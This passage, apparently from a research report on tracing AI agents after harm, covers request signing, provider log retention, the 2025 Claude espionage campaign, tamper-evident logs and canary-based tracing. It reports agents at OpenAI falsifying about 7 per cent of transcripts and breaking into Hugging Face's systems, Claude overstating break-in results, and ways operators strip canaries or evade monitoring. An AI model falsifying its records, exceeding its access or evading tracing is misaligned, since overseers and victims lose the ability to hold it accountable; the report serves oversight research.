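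Willison called the signature a "rock-solid" way to identify traffic from ChatGPT's agent. He was right, but identifying a visitor does not explain why it came. Just over a minute after the agent's visit, Microsoft's Bingbot requested the same obscure page, and Yandex's crawler requested a second test page. Willison confirmed that both crawlers were genuine and announced that ChatGPT seemed to be leaking addresses to search engines. The real cause was a Cloudflare feature that alerts search engines to new content, which he had apparently switched on himself.

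A genuine request can also fail the signature check. SeatGeek's engineers list mistakes that make a site reject such requests, such as including the query string in the path or assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order. OpenAI warns website owners that a relay can remove the signature headers. A site should therefore rule out bugs of its own before treating an invalid signature as a forgery.

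### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that "a holder of a key that URL publishes signed the covered message". It doesn't prove who runs the agent, that the agent is harmless, or that anyone authorised the request.

Some companies promise more from signing. Browserbase, the cloud-browser company, wrote that it would let them "assert the good intentions of our customer's agents". Browserbase may well screen its customers, and a site may have good reason to trust that screening. But the trust has to be based on Browserbase's record, because a signature is equally valid on a malicious request and an honest one.

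A signature identifies a web address whose owner has published a key. It doesn't directly identify the client software, the model, the account or the legal person, so how much more an investigator can learn depends on who owns the address.

When the provider runs the agent, a site can trace the signature to a company that knows who its users are. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* distinguishes crawlers, which work for the company that runs them, from agents, which work for that company's users. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* marks ChatGPT agent's access as "Intermediary", meaning end users can control what it does. A site with a complaint can give OpenAI the page, the time and the nonce. If OpenAI has logged the nonce, it can find the session directly instead of searching all its agents' activity from that minute. This would close much of the observability gap for agents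 that run on the provider's machines.

OpenAI would also find it hard to deny having sent the request, because only OpenAI should have the private key. Meunier and Major therefore forbid signatures based on a secret that the signer and the site share, since the site could have forged the request itself.

An operator that runs its own agent can also have its own key and domain. A valid signature then leads to that domain, which may reveal almost nothing about the operator, but the site can at least recognise the same signer when it returns. Meunier and Major list this continuity as one of the protocol's two aims and make a link to a domain name optional. As an intermediate arrangement, Cloudflare has described registering the public keys of customers of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. A signature could then presumably identify one of Amazon's business customers, though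 Cloudflare notes that the method doesn't identify individual users.

Two parties can also sign the same request. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, Alice's agent uses a remote browser belonging to another company. The agent signs the request, and the browser adds a second signature that also covers the first, so the site can ask both organisations about the request. The site can conclude that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

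The designers deliberately avoided identifying people. Meunier and Major advise against giving a key to an individual, because websites could use it to track that person. The working group's charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, places end-user authentication out of scope.

### What a hostile operator can still do

An operator who controls the client software can send unsigned requests, and Meunier and Major acknowledge that a site can infer nothing from a missing signature. Only an agent running on the provider's machines is certain to sign its requests regardless of what its user wants.

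Domains are cheap, so an operator whose domain has acquired a bad reputation can also register another and sign under that name. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". A new domain can also mislead people if its name resembles that of a well-known company. The signature would correctly identify the lookalike domain, but someone skimming a log could easily blame the company.

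To frame someone convincingly, an attacker needs their private key. A thief who has it can sign requests that no site can distinguish from the victim's. Meunier and Major provide no way to revoke a key, so the victim can only remove it from the directory and wait for each site to fetch a new copy. Their sample directory lets sites keep a copy for one day, so a site that fetched it just before the victim removed the key may accept the thief's signatures for almost a day afterward.

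A signature is strong evidence of which key signed a request but weaker evidence of who used the key, because the owner may have lent it or had it stolen. The signature looks the same in either case, so an owner who lent the key can later claim it was stolen. Keeping the key in a security chip makes it harder to copy, but anyone who controls the machine may still be able to make the chip sign requests.

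#### Replaying a request

Someone who can read a signed request can send it again without the key. Encryption hides requests from most outsiders, but the website's hosting companies can read them, and so can some relays. If the signature covers only the site's domain, that person can attach it to any request to that site, for any page and with any content, until the signature expires. The signature Willison captured was much less useful for this because it covered the method and path and expired after an hour. It also had a nonce, which a site can use to reject repeats of the same request.

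Nonces don't prevent every replay, according to *Replay attacks on HTTP Signatures* by Hoyland and Patton. Many websites use more than one cloud company to handle their traffic. One of those companies could copy a request it had received and send it to another, which wouldn't know that the nonce had already been used. Hoyland and Patton propose including in the signature a value derived from the encrypted connection, so that the copy would fail on a different connection. But an honest request would also fail if it went through a relay with its own encrypted connection to the site, and they hadn't found a solution to that.

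Replay is a fairly weak way to frame someone, since it mostly repeats what the victim's agent has already done, at about the same time. Replay matters more if each request costs money. Hoyland and Patton imagine a site that charges bots $0.02 a request, where a dishonest cloud company could run up a bot's bill by replaying its requests.

#### Misusing a signed agent

A hostile operator doesn't need to attack the signature if a provider will sign its requests. Anyone with a ChatGPT account can direct OpenAI's agent, and every request the agent sends will have a genuine signature, whatever its purpose. The SQL injection attack through ChatGPT's infrastructure that DataDome described could have had a valid signature. The receiving party would correctly trace it to OpenAI, and OpenAI could presumably trace it to an account. If the account was stolen or fake, investigators would still have to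 identify the person using it.

This kind of misuse is also harder for a site to respond to. Blocking chatgpt.com would stop the attacker and all of the agent's honest users. The site can't block only the attacker, because the signature is the same for everyone, so it needs OpenAI to act.

#### Changing the record later

The operator can't alter a signed request that the site has saved. But it can remove the public key from its directory and later deny having published it. The site's encrypted connection to the directory proved where the key came from, but only to the site and only at that moment. A saved copy of the directory helps, and a copy from an independent party would be more convincing to a court.

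### Admitting only listed signers

A hostile operator can't forge another signer's signature without the private key, but it can leave its requests unsigned, and an ordinary website will still answer them. A site can change this by serving agents only if they sign and their signer is on an approved list. A newly registered domain won't be on the list, so the operator needs a listed signer's key or an account with a listed provider, either of which gives an investigator a lead.

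It is hard to decide which visitors the rule should apply to, because people using browsers don't sign their requests. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a common approach, in which the site demands authentication only from visitors that behave like bots, for example by sending very fast requests or trying to copy the whole site. This works well against bulk copying, but an agent that visits three pages at human speed in an ordinary browser may never be asked to authenticate.

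*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a simple format for such a list, called a registry. It contains web addresses, each leading to a description of one signer. The description can include a name, a contact address, the agent's purpose, how many requests to expect and which robots.txt rules the agent follows. Signers write these descriptions themselves, and nearly every field is optional. Anyone can publish a registry, even as a file on GitHub.

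A registry's value for tracing therefore depends on what its curator checks before adding a signer. A listing gives an investigator a lead if the curator verified company records, but it is only a claim if the curator accepts every submission. The curator can also remove a signer, and Guerreiro and colleagues describe a way to notify sites when that happens. Removal is a penalty if getting back on the list is slow or expensive. Otherwise, a hostile operator can treat each listing as disposable.

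*Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) explains why sites and some bot operators want better identification. Sites now mostly block unwelcome bots by IP address, which also blocks anyone else who uses that address, possibly long afterwards. Those blocked get no explanation and have little recourse. Small operators suffer most, because they rent shared addresses and lose their reputation whenever they change hosts. If bots signed their requests, a small operator could keep its reputation after a move, and a site could audit whether a particular bot obeyed robots.txt. Nottingham reports little disagreement about auditing, but says people dispute whether identity should be used to control access.

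### The gatekeeper objection

If most sites required a listed signature, whoever ran the popular lists would have great influence over which agents could use the web. Cloudflare is the main candidate, since it proposed Web Bot Auth, employs one of the current draft's two authors and two of the registry proposal's three, and sells the bot protection that enforces such rules. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) says that Cloudflare handles over 16 per cent of global internet traffic and began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) objects that the design makes Cloudflare both the judge of which agents get access and the route by which they get it, although he considers signing each request the right long-term approach.

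These concerns nearly stopped the IETF's work at its first working-group meeting, in November 2025. So many participants questioned the purpose of the work that the chairs dropped the detailed presentations and went back to discussing the problem. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, using a bot to check the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. Gillmor also argued that if evasion continued, the main effect would be a fast lane for well-resourced providers. Alissa Cooper doubted that identity was a good proxy for behaviour and was more worried about small, independent operators than commercial ones.

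Cloudflare answers that anyone can publish a registry and website owners can choose which curators to trust. This makes it possible to avoid a single gatekeeper, but one may still emerge because most website owners won't compare registries, and many will probably accept whatever their protection service recommends. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), a study of what websites serve to automated readers, found that agents' access already depends on how intermediaries enforce the rules. The objection is strongest for ordinary public pages, where an unlisted researcher or accessibility tool may have as good a claim to access as a listed company. It is weaker for a service that can cause serious harm if misused and already requires its users to register.

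Rescorla and Barnes propose a way to limit bots without identifying them. An organisation they call an anchor vets each bot operator, perhaps by checking that it is a registered company, and gives it an endorsement. The bot then proves to the site that it has an endorsement from that anchor, using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing else. In return it gets an anonymous credential that is valid for a limited number of requests. The site can slow down or cut off a bot that exceeds its limit, but it can't tell which of the anchor's customers sent a request or link one visit to the next.

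That protects the Consumer Reports bot from being singled out, but it removes most of the tracing value. Even the anchor can't work back from a request to the operator it vetted. Rescorla and Barnes accept that their system doesn't support lists of individual bots or audits of their behaviour, and that it makes some patterns of misuse harder to detect. The IETF (2026) scheduled 40 minutes for each proposal at its July meeting, and it adopted the signature draft six weeks later. The argument over anonymity still matters for tracing, because a hostile operator who can pass an anchor's vetting has little reason to sign under a name if sites accept anonymous credentials instead.

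### Signed payments

Compulsory signatures suit payments better than ordinary web pages. A shop can refuse to sell to an anonymous agent, and a bank can refuse to approve the charge. Both can lose money if the buyer later disputes the purchase, so they have reason to demand proof.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, provides that proof with a mandate, a signed record of what the buyer authorised. A buyer who is present can sign the final basket and price, while one who wants the agent to shop alone can sign limits in advance, such as "two tickets, no more than $200". The shop and the payment companies can check the mandate before the sale and keep it in case of a dispute.

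A mandate shows whether someone authorised the action, which Web Bot Auth does not. For example, OpenAI now encourages partner sites to let its cloud browser through to sign-in and checkout, though it originally told website owners that the browser couldn't sign in to sites or complete payments. The signature on the browser's requests shows that they came from ChatGPT, but not that the cardholder agreed to buy anything.

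If a mandate is compulsory, a hostile operator can't leave it out, and can't forge one without the buyer's key. An attacker would have to steal the key, trick the buyer into signing, or manipulate an agent that already has permission to spend. For example, a dishonest seller might persuade such an agent to pay $199 for tickets worth $50. The mandate would be genuine and the purchase within its limits, so the records would identify the buyer, who is the victim.

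## Records kept by the model provider

An operator that runs its own client software can usually strip the labels and signatures from its agent's traffic. But if the agent uses a hosted model, its model calls go to the provider, which can log every one on machines the operator doesn't control. How useful these logs are for tracing depends on what the provider stores and for how long.

### What each call leaves behind

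Besides the input, output, time, session and account, the provider can record the IP address each call came from. Payment records may add a card or a company's billing address.

OpenAI's guide to its data controls separates customer content, such as prompts and responses, from "system data", such as account details, usage statistics and billing information. Most privacy arrangements remove only the content. An investigator might then be able to tell that an account made 400 calls on a Tuesday afternoon, but not what they were about.

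The operator can't edit the provider's records because the provider's server writes them. Client software commonly resends the whole conversation with each call, so an operator can change the earlier part before resending it. If the provider kept the earlier call, it has both versions, and the difference between them may be informative.

Some customers can delete records. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes chats from its back-end storage within 30 days after users of its consumer apps delete them. OpenAI's business customers can export and delete their own data through an interface, but they can't use it to delete what OpenAI logs for audit or security.

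To plant a false record in someone else's account, an operator needs that customer's credentials.

### What the records miss

A provider's log records an external action only if the provider performed it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists several tools that run on the customer's side. When Claude operates a computer, the screenshots and files stay in the customer's environment, and when it operates a browser, Anthropic doesn't run the browser actions. The log also doesn't show any changes the client software made to a web page before the call or to an instruction after it.

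A provider's records don't include calls to other providers. An operator can have one company's model plan a job and another company's model write the messages, and neither company's log will cover the whole job. Even the records for a single model may be in several places. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon and Google as well as directly, and for some of those services the cloud company holds the retained data, so an investigator who has identified the model as Claude may still have to request the records from Amazon.

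### How long the records last

The main limit on later tracing is that providers delete their records. The retention periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Covered Models*, OpenAI's guide, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and the documentation for Google's cloud service.

| Service | How long the company keeps prompts and responses | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
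| Claude through Anthropic's API, most models | Deletes them within 30 days | Up to 2 years if a classifier flags them |
| Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors | At least 30 days | Longer for a safety investigation or legal duty |
| OpenAI's API, most functions | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Google's Gemini API | 55 days | |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Keeps prompts only after a classifier flags suspicious activity, for up to 90 days | Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default |
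| Claude Fable and Mythos, and recent GPT models, on Google Cloud | Up to 30 days | Some customers can get zero retention |

If a supplier discovered that an agent had flooded its enquiry form 45 days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI would normally have deleted their records of the agent's API calls, but Google would keep its Gemini API records for another ten days.

"Within 30 days" is also a maximum. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the company does not retain prompts and responses by default, except for models that require retention. An investigator can't assume that the record of an ordinary Claude call will still exist after a week.

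Flagged records last much longer, and Anthropic keeps the classifier's scores for up to seven years. The longer retention helps with crimes that a classifier can recognise from the text, but less with a badly configured price monitor, because each of its calls looks like ordinary business.

A court can stop a provider from deleting records, but only records that still exist. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that a court in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because it never had their data.

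### Zero retention and records held by the customer

Under a zero-retention arrangement, the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the response after processing a call. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offer this to business customers they approve. Nobody can later search those calls for a phrase from a web page or from a message the agent sent. The account and billing records presumably remain.

Zero retention has exceptions. Anthropic may still keep flagged content for up to two years. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models to investigate severe risks, but it promises to notify the customer in writing first, which would warn a hostile operator.

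The approval process probably keeps out many people who want zero retention for bad reasons. Stolen credentials are a bigger problem, because a thief who uses an approved company's key also gets that company's privacy settings.

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Examples include a state-sponsored espionage campaign and hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, sent in the hope that one will work. A system that checks each request and then deletes it can miss both.

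Many businesses responded by declining to use the new model, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. In August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep zero retention and introduced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across calls. The content stays either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but don't see the text.

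Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which Anthropic's software does the monitoring but customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys and access rules. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5 and its successors with zero data retention.

These schemes may be good for privacy and for catching misuse as it happens, but they weaken the evidence available afterwards. The operator again holds the record, so an outside investigator needs its cooperation. A company accused of misusing its own agent might not have the same reason to help as a bank whose key has been stolen, and it can usually delete records in a storage account it controls. Anthropic's announcement does not explain how Anthropic would detect a missing or altered record.

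### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of tracing that began with a provider's records. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

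The attackers had split the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but hasn't explained which signal led to the detection.

In sworn testimony to Congress that December, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the campaign's extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities. The two periods total at most 24 days, so even calls that no classifier had flagged could still have been within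 a 30-day limit.

#### What the records showed

Anthropic concluded from the volume and timing of the calls that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At the peak there were thousands of requests, often several per second, too fast for a person to type. In a typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. Much more text went into Claude than came out, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analysing stolen data rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

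These are sensible inferences about how the group used Claude, but the log is weaker evidence of what happened on the victims' networks. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An investigator who counted every success reported in the log would have included break-ins that never occurred. Anthropic says it validated the successful break-ins but doesn't describe how in its report. The company also could see only the group's use of Claude, not any work done with another model.

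#### How Anthropic identified the group

Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The usage logs showed people working mostly from nine to six, taking weekends off and apparently stopping for a Chinese holiday.

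The overlap in infrastructure is probably the strongest of these clues, but it depends on knowledge of earlier attacks, which Claude's logs alone can't provide. The working hours are much weaker evidence, because China shares its time zone with Singapore and Western Australia, and a group that wanted to frame China could keep Chinese office hours. The holiday helps a little, although an impostor could take it off too. Klein said there was further evidence that he couldn't disclose.

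Even if Anthropic is right, it publicly identified a sponsored group, not the individual operators. It came somewhat closer to identifying an individual in a more recent case, when it linked a Russian espionage operation to the group Midnight Blizzard and reported that one operator was a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic described this attribution as consistent with public reporting, so outsiders could at least compare the two.

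#### What outsiders couldn't check

Reports on break-ins usually include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses and files the attackers used, so that other organisations can search their own systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* criticised Anthropic for leaving them out of its report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report contained nothing defenders could act on. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs that had information-sharing agreements with it. The technology news site BleepingComputer asked for technical details and got no answer, according to the AI Incident Database.

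Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know how often humans had intervened or how reliable the model's work had been. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is especially hard to assess because it depends on what Anthropic counted as tactical work.

Anthropic's summary originally gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second. The next day, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Readers had to take both versions on trust because nobody outside the company had the logs needed to check them.

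There is still good reason to believe the campaign happened. Anthropic notified the victims, who could compare its account with their own logs, and Graham repeated the main claims under oath. But his testimony drew on Anthropic's evidence, so it doesn't independently support the attribution to China.

### Detecting changes to a log

The operator can't alter the provider's records, but a dishonest employee or an intruder on the provider's servers might. One defence is an append-only log, which forbids editing old entries, but an administrator may be able to get around that restriction. Hash-chaining makes such tampering detectable because each new hash depends on both the previous hash and the new entry.

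Real systems use a cryptographic hash function, but ordinary arithmetic can show the idea. Suppose that accounts 12, 45 and 30 make one call each. Starting from zero, the log multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the account number and keeps the last two digits. An insider later changes the second entry to blame account 46.

| Call | Original account | Original value | Account after tampering | Value after tampering |
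|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, so 29 | 46 | 7 × 12 + 46 = 130, so 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 7 × 29 + 30 = 233, so 33 | 30 | 7 × 30 + 30 = 240, so 40 |

The insider altered only the second entry, but that changed the final value from 33 to 40. Anyone who noted the original value can tell that someone altered the log.

With arithmetic this simple, the insider could get back to 33 by also changing the third account to 23. A good cryptographic hash makes it practically impossible to find such a compensating change. The insider could still recalculate the whole chain and present 40 as the correct ending, so the provider needs to give the latest value to an independent party at regular intervals. This protects only the entries made before the last value was handed over.

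If the provider puts a hash of each call in the chain, it can also delete the text after 30 days and keep the hash. A customer with its own copy of the text could later prove that it matched what the provider had logged. The same technique would let a provider detect changes to records in a customer's storage.

None of this reveals an entry that was false when it was recorded. If faulty software had recorded account 46 when the call came from 45, the chain would have ended in 40 from the beginning and passed every later check. The chain would also preserve a client's false report that it had submitted a form.

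Anthropic says it keeps a "tamper-proof log" of every time its staff read a conversation retained under its June 2026 rules. The log protects customers against prying employees, but it doesn't prove that the conversations themselves are unaltered.

### Transcripts from the agent's own environment

A transcript of an agent's work may look like a provider record but be much less reliable. The provider's record of a model call comes from the server that ran the model. A transcript may instead come from the client software or the machine where the agent runs commands, and the operator, or even the agent, may be able to change it there. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents at OpenAI had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

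Storing a transcript on the provider's servers protects it only from tampering after it arrives. For some business customers, Anthropic stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions that ran on users' own machines, by default for six years. An operator who can modify the client could presumably alter a transcript before Anthropic receives it. Years later, that transcript might be the only record left, because the more trustworthy record of the model calls is normally deleted within weeks.

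### When the provider is the operator

Providers also run their own agents for research and testing. If one of these agents causes harm, the company under investigation holds the records. Chocron and colleagues assume an honest provider, which is reasonable when someone else runs the agent but harder to rely on when the provider does. The provider could leave calls out of the log, delete records on schedule or describe them selectively. A hash chain would expose only changes to entries the provider had already logged.

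METR's investigation illustrates what outside review can achieve and where it depends on the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI test. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for a total of six days. They received more than a thousand transcripts, and when they reported that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more.

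OpenAI also set the dates the investigation could cover and could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although METR's private report had included more than a hundred. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

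METR knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and acknowledged that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stood by its findings. An investigator with a legal right to the records would not need the company's permission to return.

In this case, Hugging Face had its own logs, which OpenAI couldn't edit, and had begun its own inquiry. When a provider investigates itself, the victim's records are the best check on its account of events. It would also help if the provider had deposited its chain values with someone else before the incident.

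### Operators who run the model themselves

An operator that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own hardware leaves no provider record. If it rents the hardware, the cloud company has a customer account for it but need not log prompts. Even a cloud company that hosts the model itself may not keep the text. Google, for example, turns prompt logging off by default for the open models it hosts.

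An operator who avoids the provider has to use a less capable model. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones.

The espionage case offers some support for Chocron and colleagues' view that malicious operators mostly use hosted models anyway, since a well-resourced group chose Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found the choice odd, because Chinese state hackers have private models and Anthropic was likely to notice the hackers' activity. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen. If so, the case is weak evidence about operators who want to hide. The evidence is also biased, because providers can report the misuse they find in their logs, but nobody has similar logs for models that people run themselves.

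Provider records may not stay useful for long, even if open-weight models always remain some months behind hosted ones. If they are eight months behind, for example, then in eight months an operator can use its own machines for work that requires a hosted model today. The espionage group used the September 2025 version of Claude with mostly open-source hacking tools, and open-weight models have very probably passed that level since.

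On the other hand, intruders may want the best model available despite the logging, because defenders also use the newest hosted models to find and repair weaknesses first. A break-in that worked in 2025 may fail in 2027. This pressure hardly exists for harassment, spam or fake enquiries, where the victim often has no comparable defence. An open-weight model is probably already good enough for those tasks, and hostile operators who still use hosted models for them do so mainly for convenience.

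## Matching an outside event to a provider's records

A provider's records help an investigator only if someone can find the right session among the tens of thousands that may have been running at the time. The most direct way to find it is to search for text the investigator knows passed through the model.

US investigators have tried something similar with a human user. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses a federal warrant asking OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user who the government believed ran websites hosting child sexual abuse material. According to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, the suspect had told an undercover investigator about using ChatGPT. The prompts seemed unrelated to the alleged crimes, but the government could ask OpenAI about them.

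Few suspects will describe their prompts to the police. Chocron and colleagues therefore propose that investigators supply the searchable text themselves.

### Planting a canary

A canary is distinctive content that someone places where an agent will read it, so that it ends up in the provider's log. In the protocol of Chocron and colleagues, an "authority" does the planting on the victim's behalf. This could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or another accountable organisation. The protocol has four steps:

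1. The authority puts a canary into content that the agent is about to read.
2. It notes when the agent reads it.
3. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to the provider.
4. The provider searches the sessions active in that window and looks up the account behind any match. It can then warn or suspend the customer itself, or give the account details to the authority if the law allows.

Suppose an agent keeps flooding a supplier's enquiry form. On its next visit, at 14:03, the agent reads a page on the supplier's site that includes the reference code RMA-7T4Q19. The authority then asks providers to search a few minutes of sessions around that time for the code. This doesn't require the supplier to know which model the agent uses or the provider to have seen the form.

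Chocron and colleagues call such a code a lexical canary, a distinctive sequence of text that the provider can find by exact matching. Accidental matches are very unlikely because six random letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion codes. Even if each of 20,000 sessions contained one random code of the same form, the chance of any match would be about 1 in 100,000. When the text reached the model unchanged, exact search found nearly every planted code in their test conversations and produced almost no false matches.

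Honest operators may change the text too, because many agents strip a web page down before sending it to the model. Chocron and colleagues tested seven common ways of doing this. Codes in hidden parts of the page often disappeared, while codes in the visible text survived more than 60 per cent of the time even under the harshest method. An authority that doesn't know how an agent cleans its pages should therefore put the code in text that the agent has to read.

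The search takes little computation. In tests on up to 13,000 documents, search time grew in proportion to the number of documents searched. A provider's search time therefore depends on the number of sessions in the window, however large its archive is.

### When the operator rewrites the text

A hostile operator can have another program rewrite everything before the model sees it. When Chocron and colleagues had a second model paraphrase their test conversations, only about a fifth of the planted codes survived. They had told that model to keep reference codes intact, so an operator trying to remove the codes could presumably eliminate more of them.

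Their answer is the semantic canary, a signal carried by the meaning, style or structure of the content instead of its exact wording. In a conversation, the authority might present every choice as a dilemma or give oddly precise figures. A web page might resemble a local business's site or an online forum. The provider looks for these properties with a classifier, a program trained to estimate whether each one is present.

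A single property of this kind would match far too many sessions. The authority therefore secretly draws *k* properties at random from a list of *n* suitable ones and plants them all. The provider counts a session as a match if its classifier finds at least *m* of the *k*. This allows for properties that the operator removed or the classifier missed. A higher *m* reduces false matches but makes the provider more likely to miss the right session.

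The secret draw makes guessing difficult. Suppose there are 28 properties on the list, the authority plants five, and a match requires three. The operator escapes by removing at least three of the planted five. If the operator always removes the same *s* properties, without knowing the draw, the probability of escape is

P(escape) = Σ C(s, i) × C(n − s, k − i) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the sum runs from i = k − m + 1 up to k or s, whichever is smaller. Removing seven of the 28 properties gives the operator an 8 per cent chance of escape, removing 14 gives 50 per cent, and removing 21 gives 92 per cent. To be certain of escaping, the operator must remove at least 26.

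Secrecy doesn't help against an operator who rewrites every property on the list. The protocol then relies on the rewriting to harm the agent's work. For example, an agent trying to break into a server needs the names of the server's files, and an agent collecting prices needs to know whether it is looking at a shop. Chocron and colleagues call a canary "utility-bearing" if removing it makes the agent worse at its task.

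The properties must also be reasonably common, or the operator could watch for unusual ones. Chocron and colleagues checked each candidate property against 500 ordinary items and kept those that appeared at similar, moderate rates. But common properties also turn up in innocent sessions.

### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. For web agents, they used 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and had a model rewrite pages to include the chosen properties. For conversations, they used 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked examples, all written by a small Qwen model. For cyber agents, they built 15 deliberately vulnerable websites and had an agent using a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model try to find a secret hidden in each one.

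They also tested targeted rewriting, in which the operator's program knows the whole list of properties and tries to make each one it finds look like something else. It doesn't know which ones the authority drew. With five planted properties, the results were as follows:

| Setting | Recovery without evasion | False-match rate | Recovery under targeted rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% |
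| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Cyber agents | 96.4% | 3.6% | 71.4% |

Recovery is the share of marked sessions that the provider's search found. The false-match rate is the share of unmarked sessions that the search wrongly named.

The method held up well on web pages and badly in conversation, probably because the properties planted in conversation are easier to remove. The web properties mostly describe a page's purpose, which is hard to disguise without changing what the agent came to read. The conversational properties are habits of speech, such as using Latin phrases or asking rhetorical questions, and a scam agent can work from a plainer version of its victim's message that leaves them out.

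Planting more properties helps recovery. With nine in a conversation, recovery under targeted rewriting was 92 per cent when a match required only two and 47 per cent when it required four, but the lower threshold also lets in more false matches.

The cyber figures come from only 28 marked sessions. The search found 27 of them when there was no evasion and 20 under targeted rewriting. With so few sessions, the true detection rate under rewriting could plausibly be anywhere from about 53 to 85 per cent.

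The false-match rate for web pages is high enough to be a serious problem. An earlier version of the paper used different page properties and reported almost no false matches among roughly 7,000 unmarked pages. The newer version deliberately uses common properties, which probably explains part of the increase.

#### What evasion costs the operator

The best evidence that evading tracing makes an agent less effective comes from a cyber test with planted codes. The agent succeeded in 23 of 45 attempts with unfiltered input, but in only 4 of 45 when a filter searched the input for tracking marks. The filter still let through 77 per cent of the codes in file names and 70 per cent of those in visible identifiers. An operator using it would have lost most of the agent's usefulness and still been traceable. But the filter was another copy of the same small model, and a more capable one might remove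 the codes with much less harm to the agent's performance.

In the cyber tests, evading semantic canaries didn't clearly reduce the agent's success rate. With five properties planted, the agent succeeded in six of 28 attempts when nobody interfered and in seven of 28 under targeted rewriting. Chocron and colleagues attribute this to the small sample. The agent succeeded in 46 per cent of attempts on the original pages, so planting the canaries may have lowered its success rate more than evading them did.

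An operator could also refuse to read any page that seems to contain too many of the listed properties. In one cyber test, refusing pages with five or more would have discarded 63 per cent of ordinary pages. The provider needed to look only for the seven properties in the secret draw, and it wrongly matched 3.8 per cent of ordinary pages.

Another result casts doubt on this apparently large advantage for the provider. On marked pages, the classifier reported an average of almost 25 of the 28 properties, although the authority had planted at most seven. On unmarked pages it reported about six. A page with 25 reported properties would pass a five-of-seven test for 99 per cent of all possible draws. The classifier therefore seems to have responded mainly to something that marked pages have in common, perhaps that they contain more text, rather than to the properties in the secret draw. If so,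 an operator with a similar classifier might spot marked pages while giving up few ordinary ones. A provider might also confuse two simultaneous investigations.

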